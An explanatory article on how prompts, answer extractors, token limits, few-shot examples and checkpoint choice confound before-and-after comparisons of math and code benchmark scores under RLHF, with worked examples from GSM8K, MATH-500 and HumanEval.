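# Evaluation confounds when measuring math and code accuracy before and after RLHF

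## How a math or code score is produced

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write replies that people prefer. Some researchers report that it makes models worse at mathematics and programming, while others report that it makes them better. The evidence is usually a test score from before the training and another from after. Each score depends on the model's ability, but also on how the tester words the question, how long a reply the tester allows, and how a program finds the answer in that reply. Because RLHF changes how a model writes, the score can change even if the model's mathematical ability doesn't, and a real loss of ability can go unnoticed.

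### Base model, SFT model, RLHF

A base model has only learned to continue text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. Developers train the base model further on example instructions with good replies to produce a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. RLHF usually starts from the SFT model. The saved weights from any of these stages are called a checkpoint.

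*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard RLHF recipe. The team first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. Contractors then ranked alternative replies to prompts from a set of about 33,000, and the team trained a reward model to predict which reply a person would prefer. Finally, the team used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its replies scored higher on the reward model. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the preferred and rejected replies without a separate reinforcement learning loop, and people often count it as RLHF too.

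No step in this recipe checks arithmetic. When the contractors sorted the reward model's prompts by use, they had no separate category for mathematics or programming. Requests to generate text made up 45.6% of the prompts, open questions 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2% and chat 8.4%.

The effect of that training on math accuracy is hard to predict. If hardly any of the comparisons involve a calculation, the training may not change the model's arithmetic. Accuracy could rise if the contractors tend to favor correct replies, or because the model gets better at doing what a prompt asks. *CONGRAD* (2025), a study of preference training in many languages, suggests that better instruction following explains small gains on two general knowledge and science tests. Accuracy could also fall, since a reward model may score a fluent wrong solution above a terse right one, and every update changes weights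 that the model also uses for arithmetic.

Some early evidence suggests that training on preferences teaches a model less about whether an output is correct than about how good it is. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) compared preference training with imitation of good examples as ways to teach a model to tell good outputs from bad ones. Preference training did clearly better when the outputs could be ranked, as with summaries, but there was little difference when an output could only pass or fail, as with code.

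An "alignment tax" is a loss of ability that comes from training a model to behave as people want. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Ouyang and colleagues used it for drops on tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation, which they greatly reduced by mixing in further training on ordinary text. They measured these drops from GPT-3, a base model, while *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) measured from the SFT model, so the term can refer to different comparisons. The newer, related term "safety tax" often means a loss of reasoning ability in particular, as *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) notes.

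### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. For grade-school mathematics the usual one is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built from about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps each. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* puts 1,319 of them in the test set. (Hugging Face is a site where developers share models and data.)

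One question in a copy of GSM8K on Hugging Face is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The question asks how much she makes a day. The reference solution calculates 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, then ends with the line "#### 18". Every reference solution ends with "####" and a number.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 high school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Its answers can be fractions or formulas, so a program puts them into a standard form before checking for an exact match. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested on a representative subset of 500 test problems, now known as MATH-500.

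HumanEval and MBPP test programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten problems. Each problem gives the model the top of a Python function with a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. An easy one starts with `def incr_list(l: list):`. The function should return the list with every element increased by 1, and the description includes an example in which `[1, 2, 3]` becomes `[2, 3, 4]`. A correct completion is one line, `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. The tester then runs the finished function against hidden checks called unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average.

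*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) introduced MBPP ("Mostly Basic Programming Problems"), a set of 974 short programming tasks for beginners, 500 of them for testing. Each prompt describes the task in a sentence of plain English and, unlike HumanEval's, always includes three of the checks as code, such as `assert check(70) == False`.

These tests are old, and current leading models largely solve them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated once the best models score near its ceiling and their scores are too close to tell apart. It found that 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated, and it gives HumanEval as an example of how fast this happens. The old tests still matter here because the studies of RLHF used them, and understanding those studies' findings requires knowing how the scores were produced.

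### One question through the whole chain

Scoring a checkpoint on a single question, such as the one about Janet's eggs, takes six steps, and somebody has chosen a setting for each. Together, these settings are called the protocol, and the software that applies them to thousands of questions is called a harness.

The tester first writes a prompt. For a base model, this prompt normally has several solved questions before the real one (a "few-shot" prompt) so that the model continues the pattern. Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 12* of a course on RLHF that eight examples are customary for GSM8K, and that testers now rarely show examples to a chat model. The EvalScope harness has one template with examples and one without, and both ask for step-by-step reasoning with the final answer in a LaTeX box.

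The chat template comes next. It adds special markers that separate the user's words from the model's and from any standing instructions. Another copy of GSM8K on Hugging Face already splits the egg question this way, with the request for a boxed answer as a standing instruction and the question as the user's message. Chat models have been trained on text in this format, while base models mostly have not.

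The model then writes its reply one token at a time. At every step, the harness can take the most likely token ("greedy" decoding, or temperature 0) or draw at random from the likely ones. Cobbe and colleagues took one reply per question at temperature 0. Austin and colleagues drew 80 programs per task at temperature 0.5. With several samples per problem, a tester can report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k replies is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

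A reply ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches the token limit, which was 4,096 for GSM8K-style questions in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). Many harnesses also stop generation at certain strings. A user of Hugging Face's public leaderboard described one case in *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*. The model had to average three typing speeds. When allowed to finish, it wrote that one adds the speeds and divides by 3, followed by a colon, the correct calculation and "#### 52". The leaderboard's software stopped at the colon, found no answer and marked the reply wrong. The leaderboard team replied that it had kept the harness's original design so that anyone could reproduce the scores. The harness had since changed, but the team lacked the computing power to retest more than 6,000 models.

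In the fifth step, a program called the extractor looks for the final answer in the reply. XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, includes two extractors for GSM8K: a strict one that accepts only a number directly after "#### ", and a flexible one that takes the last number it finds. The grader then compares the extracted text with the reference answer, here "18".

The table gives three invented replies to the egg question. A careful human reader would mark all three correct.

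| Reply | Strict extractor | Flexible extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Janet sells 16 - 3 - 4 = 9 eggs. 9 * 2 = 18. #### 18 | 18, right | 18, right |
| Janet has 9 eggs left after breakfast and baking. At $2 each, she makes **$18 per day**. | nothing found, wrong | 18, right |
| 9 eggs at $2 each is 18. #### 18 Confidence: 95% | 18, right | 95, wrong |

The first reply is typical of a base model that has just read eight solutions with "####" at the end. The second is how a chat assistant tends to talk, and it scores zero under the strict extractor. The flexible extractor can also fail. If the second reply had ended with "she makes $18.", the XTuner pattern would have extracted "18." with the full stop, which doesn't match "18".

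Code scoring follows the same steps but can go wrong in different ways. Chen and colleagues cut each HumanEval reply at the point where it began a new function, class, comment, if-statement or print command, because the model would otherwise keep generating text. This works for a model that continues the function, but a chat model may open with a sentence of explanation, which Python cannot run.

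### When a setting becomes a confound

Plenty of settings lower scores without doing any harm to a comparison. If a clumsy extractor takes four points off the model before RLHF and four points off the model after it, both scores are too low and the difference between them is still right. The trouble starts when the setting costs one checkpoint more than the other. A setting is a confound, for a before-and-after comparison, when changing it changes the difference. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it takes four scores to compute:

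interaction = (after − before under protocol 1) − (after − before under protocol 2)

Rearranging the same four numbers gives the effect of switching protocols on the later checkpoint's score, minus its effect on the earlier checkpoint's score. If the switch lowers both scores by the same number of points, the result is zero.

Suppose protocol 2 is a patient human who reads every reply, and protocol 1 is a program that misses some right answers but never accepts a wrong one. The program's score is then the true accuracy times the share of right answers that it recognizes. With made-up numbers:

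| | True accuracy, before → after | Share recognized, before → after | Reported score, before → after | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False loss | 60% → 60% | 98% → 88% | 58.8% → 52.8% | −6 points |
| Hidden loss | 60% → 55% | 88% → 96% | 52.8% → 52.8% | +5 points |
| False gain | 60% → 60% | 80% → 95% | 48.0% → 57.0% | +9 points |

A grading program measures the change in accuracy correctly only if its errors shift both checkpoints' scores by the same number of percentage points. A program that recognizes 80% of right answers from both checkpoints would report a true fall from 60% to 50% as a fall from 48% to 40%, understating the loss by two points.

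Shifts of this size occur in practice. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), human readers rescored several strong models' GSM8K replies, which a last-number extractor had already scored. Claude 3 Opus rose from 80.2% to 95.5%, and GPT-4 Turbo from 89.8% to 95.2%. GPT-4 Turbo's 9.6-point lead under the extractor became a 0.3-point deficit under human scoring. These models come from different companies, but the scoring method can change the gap between two stages of one model in the same way.

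*vSkipper* (Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki, 2026) provides a closer parallel. It compared Llama-3-8B with a version that skips some layers to save computation, using all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The modified model scored 5.53 points lower than the original with flexible extraction, but 5.31 points higher with strict extraction. Changing the extraction method therefore shifted the difference between the models by almost 11 points and reversed which one scored higher.

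The figures differ because the two models formatted their replies differently. The original model left out the "####" marker, or put something like a dollar sign after it, on about a fifth of the questions, against 9.2% for the modified model, so strict extraction lowered the original's score more. The modified model sometimes added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, and the flexible extractor mistook this for the answer in 2.9% of cases. Da and colleagues then applied one rule to both models, using the strict extractor where it found an answer and the flexible one otherwise, and measured a loss of 3.26 points. This is probably the most trustworthy of the three figures because the combined rule corrects both failures. Layer skipping changed the form of the replies only as a side effect. RLHF acts on their form directly, so there is good reason to expect it to interact with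 the extraction method as well.

A nonzero interaction does not show which protocol to trust. A tester still has to read the replies on which the two disagree and check that the gap is larger than chance would produce with so few questions. Even when the interaction is zero, the protocols may share a fault. For example, two extractors can agree perfectly about a reply that the harness had already cut off at a colon.

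## Which models to compare, and on what terms

A change in score can be attributed to RLHF only if the two models differ in nothing else. Testers often compare a base model with the finished chat model, because developers tend to release only those two. But the finished model has usually gone through SFT as well as preference training, and often through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) too. In RLVR, the reward comes from a program that checks the model's answers, mostly to math and programming questions, rather than from a model of human preferences. A chat model trained this way on thousands of math problems may beat its base model at math even if preference training reduced its accuracy.

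### Choosing the two checkpoints

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, tested four related OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, on 150 math problems:

| Model | Training after the base stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 12.7% |
| Math-only RL | RLVR | 25.3% |
| Thinking | SFT | 62.0% |
| Instruct | SFT and RLHF | 67.3% |

The instruct model beats the base model by 54.6 points, but it beats the SFT model by only 5.3, or eight questions out of 150, which could easily be chance. Even comparing the SFT and instruct models may not isolate the effect of RLHF, because this SFT model is a "thinking" model and the developers may have built the instruct model from a different SFT model.

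A fall in the score is just as hard to trace. Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, which scored 72.0% as a base model and 68.7% as an instruct model. These two scores don't show whether preference training lowered accuracy by about three points, whether it lowered accuracy by ten while another stage added seven, or whether accuracy really changed.

To isolate the effect of RLHF, a tester needs to compare the SFT model with that same model after RLHF, because SFT alone can change how a model does mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, examined the base and SFT versions of OLMo2-7B. The base version never used code to solve problems. The SFT version wrote code, which it could not run, in 98% of its replies. It got 21% of those replies right, against 40% when it used ordinary language. Anyone comparing the base model with a later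 chat model could attribute this habit to RLHF when it came from SFT.

The starting point can also change what later training does. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to partly trained base models, with and without SFT first. Without SFT, RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. After SFT, it mainly made the model more reliable on questions it could already solve some of the time. So results from RL on a base model may not hold for RLHF that starts from an SFT model.

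Comparing the base and chat models is useful for someone choosing which one to build on. But that comparison measures the combined effect of all of post-training, so a claim about RLHF requires comparing the checkpoints immediately before and after RLHF.

### The same protocol for both

The obvious way to compare two checkpoints is to test both with identical settings. This takes little work, other people can repeat it, and it removes differences caused only by scoring the models differently. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that several published RLVR gains shrank when models were evaluated with a single grader and specification.

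Identical settings can still suit one model better than the other. Li and colleagues looked at 125 GSM8K questions that a base model missed in its normal reply but solved at least once in repeated attempts. After RLVR, the model solved 46.4% of them with its own prompt format, but only 19.2% with the base model's prompt. On 85 questions from a second math benchmark, the figures were 28.2% and 14.1%. A tester who used the base model's prompt for both models would have missed at least half of this improvement.

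A shared setting can also favor the later model. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) found that extractors that look for the answer in a LaTeX box can make RLVR appear to produce large gains when the model has mostly learned to use the box.

A same-protocol test compares two models only under the settings used, which may be what the tester wants. A company that plans to replace one model with another without rewriting its prompts or software should test both models with them as they are. But someone who wants to know whether RLHF damaged the model's mathematical ability needs to rule out the possibility that the settings fit one checkpoint badly.

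### What a badly tested "before" model does

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay on seven popular papers about RL for reasoning. Some of these papers had reported large gains from rewards that carried little or no information about whether an answer was right. The essay compared each paper's score for the model before RL with the score in the model developer's release or in a standardized retest. In most of the papers the "before" score was much too low, and in quite a few cases the properly tested base model beat the RL-trained one.

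*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-focused base model from Alibaba, scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. Chandak and colleagues compared this with the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured in a retest. The table shows three of the gains that Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards*, measured from each starting score.

| What earned a reward in training | Score after training | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
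|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | 78.5% | 29.1 points | 14.2 points |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 70.8% | 21.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Any answer in a LaTeX box | 63.2% | 13.8 points | −1.1 points |

When measured from the higher starting score, the gain from correct rewards shrinks to about half its original size, and the gain from random rewards shrinks to less than a third. The gain from rewarding the use of a box disappears.

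Another of the seven papers trained a smaller Qwen model on a single example and reported that its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Lyu notes that here too, rewarding format alone recovered most of the gain.

Chandak and colleagues attributed the low starting scores to ordinary settings: unsuitable temperatures, different token limits, answers in a form that the extractor couldn't read, and prompts without solved examples. Fixing these would raise the base model's score without training. They argued that if RL mostly teaches a model to handle the test's format, it hasn't produced the new reasoning ability that the papers claimed.

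The last column of the table subtracts a score under one protocol from a score under another, which weakens this comparison too. The better protocol might have raised the trained model's score by as much, in which case the original gain would stand. Chandak and colleagues conceded that it is not entirely fair to compare a trained model tested without examples to a base model tested with them. But they argued that a method for improving reasoning should at least beat the improvement that a few examples give without further training.

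Even a developer's official score needs to be compared with care. The Qwen team's 55.4% for the 7B model is for the full MATH test set, not MATH-500. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which also measured a Qwen model below its developer's figure, notes that such a gap doesn't establish an error in either study. The essay gives good reason to doubt the size of the published gains, but only retesting both checkpoints under the same sound protocol could show how much of each gain was real.

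In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the criticized paper, the Spurious Rewards team accepted that different prompts give different baselines and make scores from different papers hard to compare. The team also reported that its findings held across several prompts. Putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training, close to the 21.4 points gained from training with random rewards.

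Nathan Lambert, a coauthor of *Spurious Rewards*, was not very surprised that formatting might matter. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, he wrote that he had long accepted that much small-scale, open work on RLVR was partly about formatting.

Formatting is probably not the whole explanation, though. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from spurious rewards mainly to the model having seen benchmark problems in earlier training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Other researchers point to the strength of the starting model, or to a quirk of the RL algorithm that reinforces whatever the model already tends to do, and the question remains open.

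These papers study RLVR and similar methods, mostly on Qwen models, so their numbers don't carry over to RLHF. An SFT model has already been trained to answer questions in a chat, so this mistake is a greater risk when an RLHF study starts from a base model, where it could even make a loss look like a gain. Suppose a base model can solve 64% of a test but scores 49% because of poor evaluation settings. RLHF then lowers its true accuracy to 55% but also trains it to answer in the expected form, so it scores the full 55%. The study would report a six-point gain even though true accuracy fell by nine points.

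### Each model at its best

One remedy is to tune the settings for each model separately. The tester tries different prompts, numbers of examples, temperatures and token limits on a set of practice questions, then runs each model once on the real test with its own best settings. If the RLHF model still does worse, poor settings are a less likely explanation. This method comes closest to measuring whether a skilled user could still get the same math performance from the model.

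The prompt search has to be equally thorough for both models. Suppose a tester tries 20 equally good prompts on 500 questions, and the true accuracy with each is 60%. If the errors were independent, the best prompt would score about 64% by luck alone. Trying 20 prompts on one model and only one on the other could therefore create a gap of up to four points between equally accurate models. Choosing prompts on separate questions from those used for the final scores removes this bias, but the model with the longer search is still more likely to get a prompt that suits it.

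It's also hard to know when to stop searching for a better prompt, because a low score after a long search may only mean that nobody has found the right one yet. Few people would have thought of trying placeholder text, and even a sensible change can have a large effect. Spurious Rewards reports that adding "Let's solve this using Python" raised the same Qwen model's score by 15.0 points and a smaller version's by 24.2.

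A more practical objection is that most people type a question and read the reply. If a model can solve a problem only after a tester has tried 50 prompts, its best score overstates what those people will get.

### The same training for both

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) proposes giving every model the same practice before the test. Developers increasingly train with the benchmarks in mind, for example by mixing instructions and exam-style questions into the pretraining text. This gives a model an advantage over others that have had less practice at that kind of task, though it isn't cheating, since the test questions are left out.

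The team took 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those from before and after November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention these practices. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise

Here C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. That advantage was 19.1 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

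Then the team fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice data. For GSM8K, this meant three passes through about 600,000 math problems. The newer models' advantage fell to 0.5 points on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero.

To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created an advantage whose cause they knew. They trained one set of older models for a single pass on practice data and left an otherwise identical set alone, which produced a gap of 22.3 points on GSM8K. After they trained both sets further on the same data, the gap fell to 0.6 points. They also report similar findings for 36 instruction and chat models. These results are encouraging for using the method on RLHF, but the study compared newer models with older ones rather than one model before and after preference training.

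However, training on 600,000 problems might teach a model a good deal of mathematics. If RLHF had damaged the model's arithmetic, that much practice might repair it, and the test would then find no loss. Knowing that the damage is easy to repair would help a developer, but it wouldn't help someone using the model as released.

The choice of practice data also matters. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. The model's MATH-500 accuracy varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

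Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. They first train the model by RL on that question to teach it the kind of reply the test requires. Then they train it on the benchmark's questions without the answer key. The model writes 32 replies to each question, and they reward the replies that match the most common answer. With this method, using a different initial question changed the MATH-500 score by less than one point.

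Wang and Heckel applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to models that others had fine-tuned from it for reasoning. In the original papers, the fine-tuned models led the base model by 27.07 points on average. After the equal training, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model even beat several of its fine-tuned successors. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, kept its lead. A Llama model showed a similar pattern on MATH-500:

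| Llama-3.2-3B model | Published score | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Base, with further math training | 0.6% | 40.52% |
| After RLVR | 50.0% | 46.27% |
| Gap | 49.4 points | 5.75 points |

A model that can reach 40% with this little help very likely had real mathematical ability to begin with, so the published 0.6% must largely reflect a failure to give answers that the test could use. Still, the published scores come from other papers with other protocols, so some of the shrinkage may come from retesting rather than from the training. The RLVR model's score fell, which hints that the protocols differed.

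A deeper problem with using this result against RLVR is that the equal training is itself RL on math questions, so the base model gets some of the training whose effect the comparison is supposed to measure. This matters less for RLHF, because training on chat preferences is very different from training on math questions. When Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH-500, scores on that half and the other half were nearly the same, so practicing on the test questions does not appear to give an unfair advantage.

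*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards, which contain no information about correct answers, to try to avoid teaching the task. But in experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards helped Qwen models much more than Llama or OLMo models. The same training can therefore help some models more than others, and RLHF might change how much it helps a given model.

Agreement between programs is a poor guide to whether they work, and Wang and Heckel say their method is unsuitable for code generation. To compare programming ability, a tester would have to go back to fine-tuning or settle for one of the other two approaches.

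### Does format count as ability?

The choice between these approaches reflects a disagreement about what the score should measure. Li and colleagues provide useful terms for part of this disagreement. They call a question "realized" if the model's normal reply is correct, and "reachable" if at least one of a fixed number of attempts is correct. They followed the same 300 questions through RLVR, with 200 attempts at each.

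Qwen2.5-32B realized 55.0% of the questions before a form of RLVR called DAPO and 69.7% after it, but the share of reachable questions fell from 96.0% to 82.7%, a loss of 40 questions. So this training made the model better for someone who asks once and worse for someone who can ask 200 times and recognize a right answer. In all four of the team's main comparisons, every question the model newly got right was one the base model could already reach. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier research, where base models often catch up with RL-trained ones when both get many attempts.

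Reachability is a generous standard because a model with a 1% chance of producing the right number on each try has an 87% chance of producing it at least once in 200 independent tries. Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses. The decline also depends on the training. Among the OLMo models, reachability with 64 attempts fell from 74.0% to 60.7% after math-only RLVR, but it was 85.3% for the instruct model, which had gone through SFT and RLHF.

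For most users, the answers a model actually gives matter more than those it could give. *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes this point about pass@1, which measures what someone gets from a system that shows a single answer. The same argument applies to format. If a prompt asks for a boxed answer and a program reads the answer from the box, a model that writes it elsewhere has failed the task. Shao and colleagues describe rewarding boxed answers as encouraging "some degree of prompt following", since Qwen's standard instructions ask for the box. Lambert, in Interconnects, says that much of instruction tuning is just getting the model to answer in the style you want. On this view, learning the format is a real improvement, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues allow that what some see as an unfair advantage may be a feature to others.

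A missing box around the answer is not a mistake in mathematics. If the prompt clearly requested the box, the model has failed to follow an instruction, but if the extractor expects a marker such as "####" and the prompt didn't specify it, the test is at fault.

The grader should accept a correct answer wherever the model clearly states it if the claim is that RLHF lowers or raises mathematical ability. It should also require the requested format if the claim is about how well the model works inside software. Testers can report both scores from the same replies. If the prompt had asked for "####" and a number, the reply that Janet "makes $18 per day" would count as correct in the first score but wrong in the second, because it lacks the requested format.

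## Few-shot examples and step-by-step reasoning

The solved questions in a few-shot prompt can include the working or leave it out. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* shows both versions of a question that asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. One version gives only the answer, 11. The other also shows that two cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. A model tends to follow the format of the examples, so it is more likely to write out its reasoning before answering if they include the working than if they give only answers. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought.

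Worked examples show the model what the task is and how to write the answer, and they prompt it to reason in writing. A base model may need all of this help, while a chat model may need none of it and may copy the examples instead of writing the fuller solutions it learned in training. So the same eight examples can help the model before RLHF and hinder it afterward.

### What the examples contribute

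Much of the benefit of few-shot examples can come from their answer format alone. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), which popularized the phrase "Let's think step by step", tested a model on arithmetic questions after giving it worked examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense. The examples helped considerably when the arithmetic questions were also multiple choice, but much less when the answer was a number. In both cases, they helped less than simply asking the model to think step by step.

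*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined the same issue in newer, instruction-tuned models. Every prompt asked for reasoning and a boxed answer, and some also included eight solved GSM8K questions. Scores fell as more of the text in those examples was replaced with "xxx", and fully blanked examples were no better than none. Keeping the words "So the answer is" preserved some of the benefit.

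That benefit came mostly from how the harness extracted answers, not from better mathematics. The harness took the last number in each reply as the answer, and without examples the models often wrote another number after the boxed one. In one case, the model correctly boxed 6 but the harness extracted 12. When Cheng and colleagues changed the extractor to read the box, the models they tested this way did best with no examples.

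Even with the extractor fixed, examples raised the accuracy of older models such as Llama 2 7B, and of the smallest Llama 3.2 model, so these models learned more than format from them. Cheng and colleagues left out base models because their replies were too erratic, so the results cover only the chat models in a before-and-after comparison.

Examples can also change which questions a model gets right while barely changing its total score. Llama-3.1-8B missed 183 GSM8K questions without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 questions were in both groups.

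### Four prompts instead of one

To separate these effects, a tester can vary whether the prompt includes solved examples and, independently, whether it asks for reasoning. This gives four prompts, and the tester runs both checkpoints on each. The scores in the table are invented.

| Prompt | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 20% | 60% | +40 |
| Question, with a request to think step by step | 57% | 60% | +3 |
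| Examples with bare answers, then the question | 18% | 35% | +17 |
| Examples with worked solutions and a request to think step by step, then the question | 60% | 58% | −2 |

Here RLHF has mainly taught the model to reason without being asked. When both checkpoints reason, they are about equally accurate. The bare answers in the third prompt make the later model less likely to reason, which lowers its accuracy by 25 points. An evaluation that used only the first prompt would show a large gain, and one that used only the last would show a small loss.

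All four prompts should state the answer format in words. Otherwise, the model can learn the format only from the examples, and the tester can't tell whether the examples helped with the mathematics or only with the formatting.

A model may reason step by step even when the prompt doesn't ask it to. In *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT usually worked through arithmetic problems step by step when given only the question, and it scored 75.8% on GSM8K. Adding "Let's think step by step" made little difference, at 74.4%. But when the prompt ended with "the answer (Arabic numerals) is", which encourages an immediate number, the score fell to 44.0%.

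The team set these results beside earlier ones for GPT-3. MultiArith is an easier set of 600 arithmetic problems.

| Test and prompt | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith, "the answer is" | 17.7% | 79.0% | 61.3 points |
| MultiArith, "step by step" | 78.7% | 96.0% | 17.3 points |
| GSM8K, "the answer is" | 10.4% | 44.0% | 33.6 points |
| GSM8K, "step by step" | 40.7% | 74.4% | 33.7 points |

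Asking for reasoning cut ChatGPT's lead by 44 points on MultiArith but did not reduce it on GSM8K, where both models gained about 30 points. The results differ partly because ChatGPT was already near the maximum score on MultiArith and had little room to improve. None of these gaps measures the effect of RLHF, because the two models differ in many other ways. But they show that a prompt can seriously confound the comparison on one benchmark and be harmless on another, so testers have to check each benchmark separately.

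ChatGPT also reasoned unprompted only on certain tasks. When it had to join the last letters of several words, it scored about 3% without a request for reasoning and 70.4% with one. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had trained it on arithmetic datasets together with step-by-step instructions, though they had no direct evidence. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) describes both ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 as reasoning by default on such problems. It also found that asking for a chain of thought helps substantially only in mathematics, logic and algorithmic problems, so including that request affects math scores more than most others.

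### When eight examples close a 30-point gap

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compares eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, once with no examples and once with eight. Each model made 20 attempts at every question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was correct (pass@20). In the table, a negative gap means the tuned model did worse than its base model.

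| Model | No examples: base | Tuned | Gap | Eight examples: base | Tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50% | 84.84% | −1.66 | 83.25% | 85.82% | +2.57 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.50% | 72.02% | −14.48 | 93.25% | 90.07% | −3.18 |
| Llama-3B | 56.71% | 61.86% | +5.15 | 73.92% | 81.27% | +7.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.65% | 67.93% | −29.72 | 92.95% | 96.06% | +3.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72% | 67.02% | −30.70 | 96.21% | 97.42% | +1.21 |
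| Llama3-70B | 90.82% | 58.15% | −32.67 | 95.37% | 91.51% | −3.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.59% | 69.90% | −26.69 | 97.12% | 95.83% | −1.29 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86% | 67.63% | −31.23 | 97.88% | 95.83% | −2.05 |

Without examples, seven of the eight tuned models scored lower than their base models, with Llama3-70B trailing by 32.67 points. With eight examples, Llama3-70B trailed by only 3.86 points, and all three Qwen3 models, which had trailed without examples, outscored their base models. For Llama3-70B, the interaction defined earlier is −32.67 − (−3.86), or about −29 points.

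Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns. But the low scores probably reflect the protocol more than the models' reasoning. Without examples, the tuned version of Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, solved 67.63% of these grade-school problems, while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B solved 84.84%. In the same study, the tuned Kimi-K2 solved 94.2% of the far harder MATH-500. A model that can solve competition problems is unlikely to fail a third of the easy ones unless something went wrong with how it wrote its answers or how the software read them.

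The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into separate JSON fields. The base models could write freely, and a small language model then extracted the first final answer it found.

The 20 attempts also meant different things. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues used chain-of-thought decoding, which takes the likeliest first tokens for a reply and continues each one greedily. For the question about Janet's eggs, one reply might begin with "Janet", another with "16" and another with "To", and each can lead to a different solution. The tuned models instead drew 20 ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.05. A temperature T raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. If one token has a probability of 60% and the other 40%, a temperature of 0.05 makes the first about 3,300 times as likely as the second:

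(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/0.05) = 1.5^20 ≈ 3,300

Most of the tuned model's 20 replies to a question would therefore be nearly the same, giving it little more than one distinct attempt. Under pass@20, many different attempts can add up to a high score even when each is unlikely to succeed, so the base models' high scores are compatible with much lower accuracy on a single reply.

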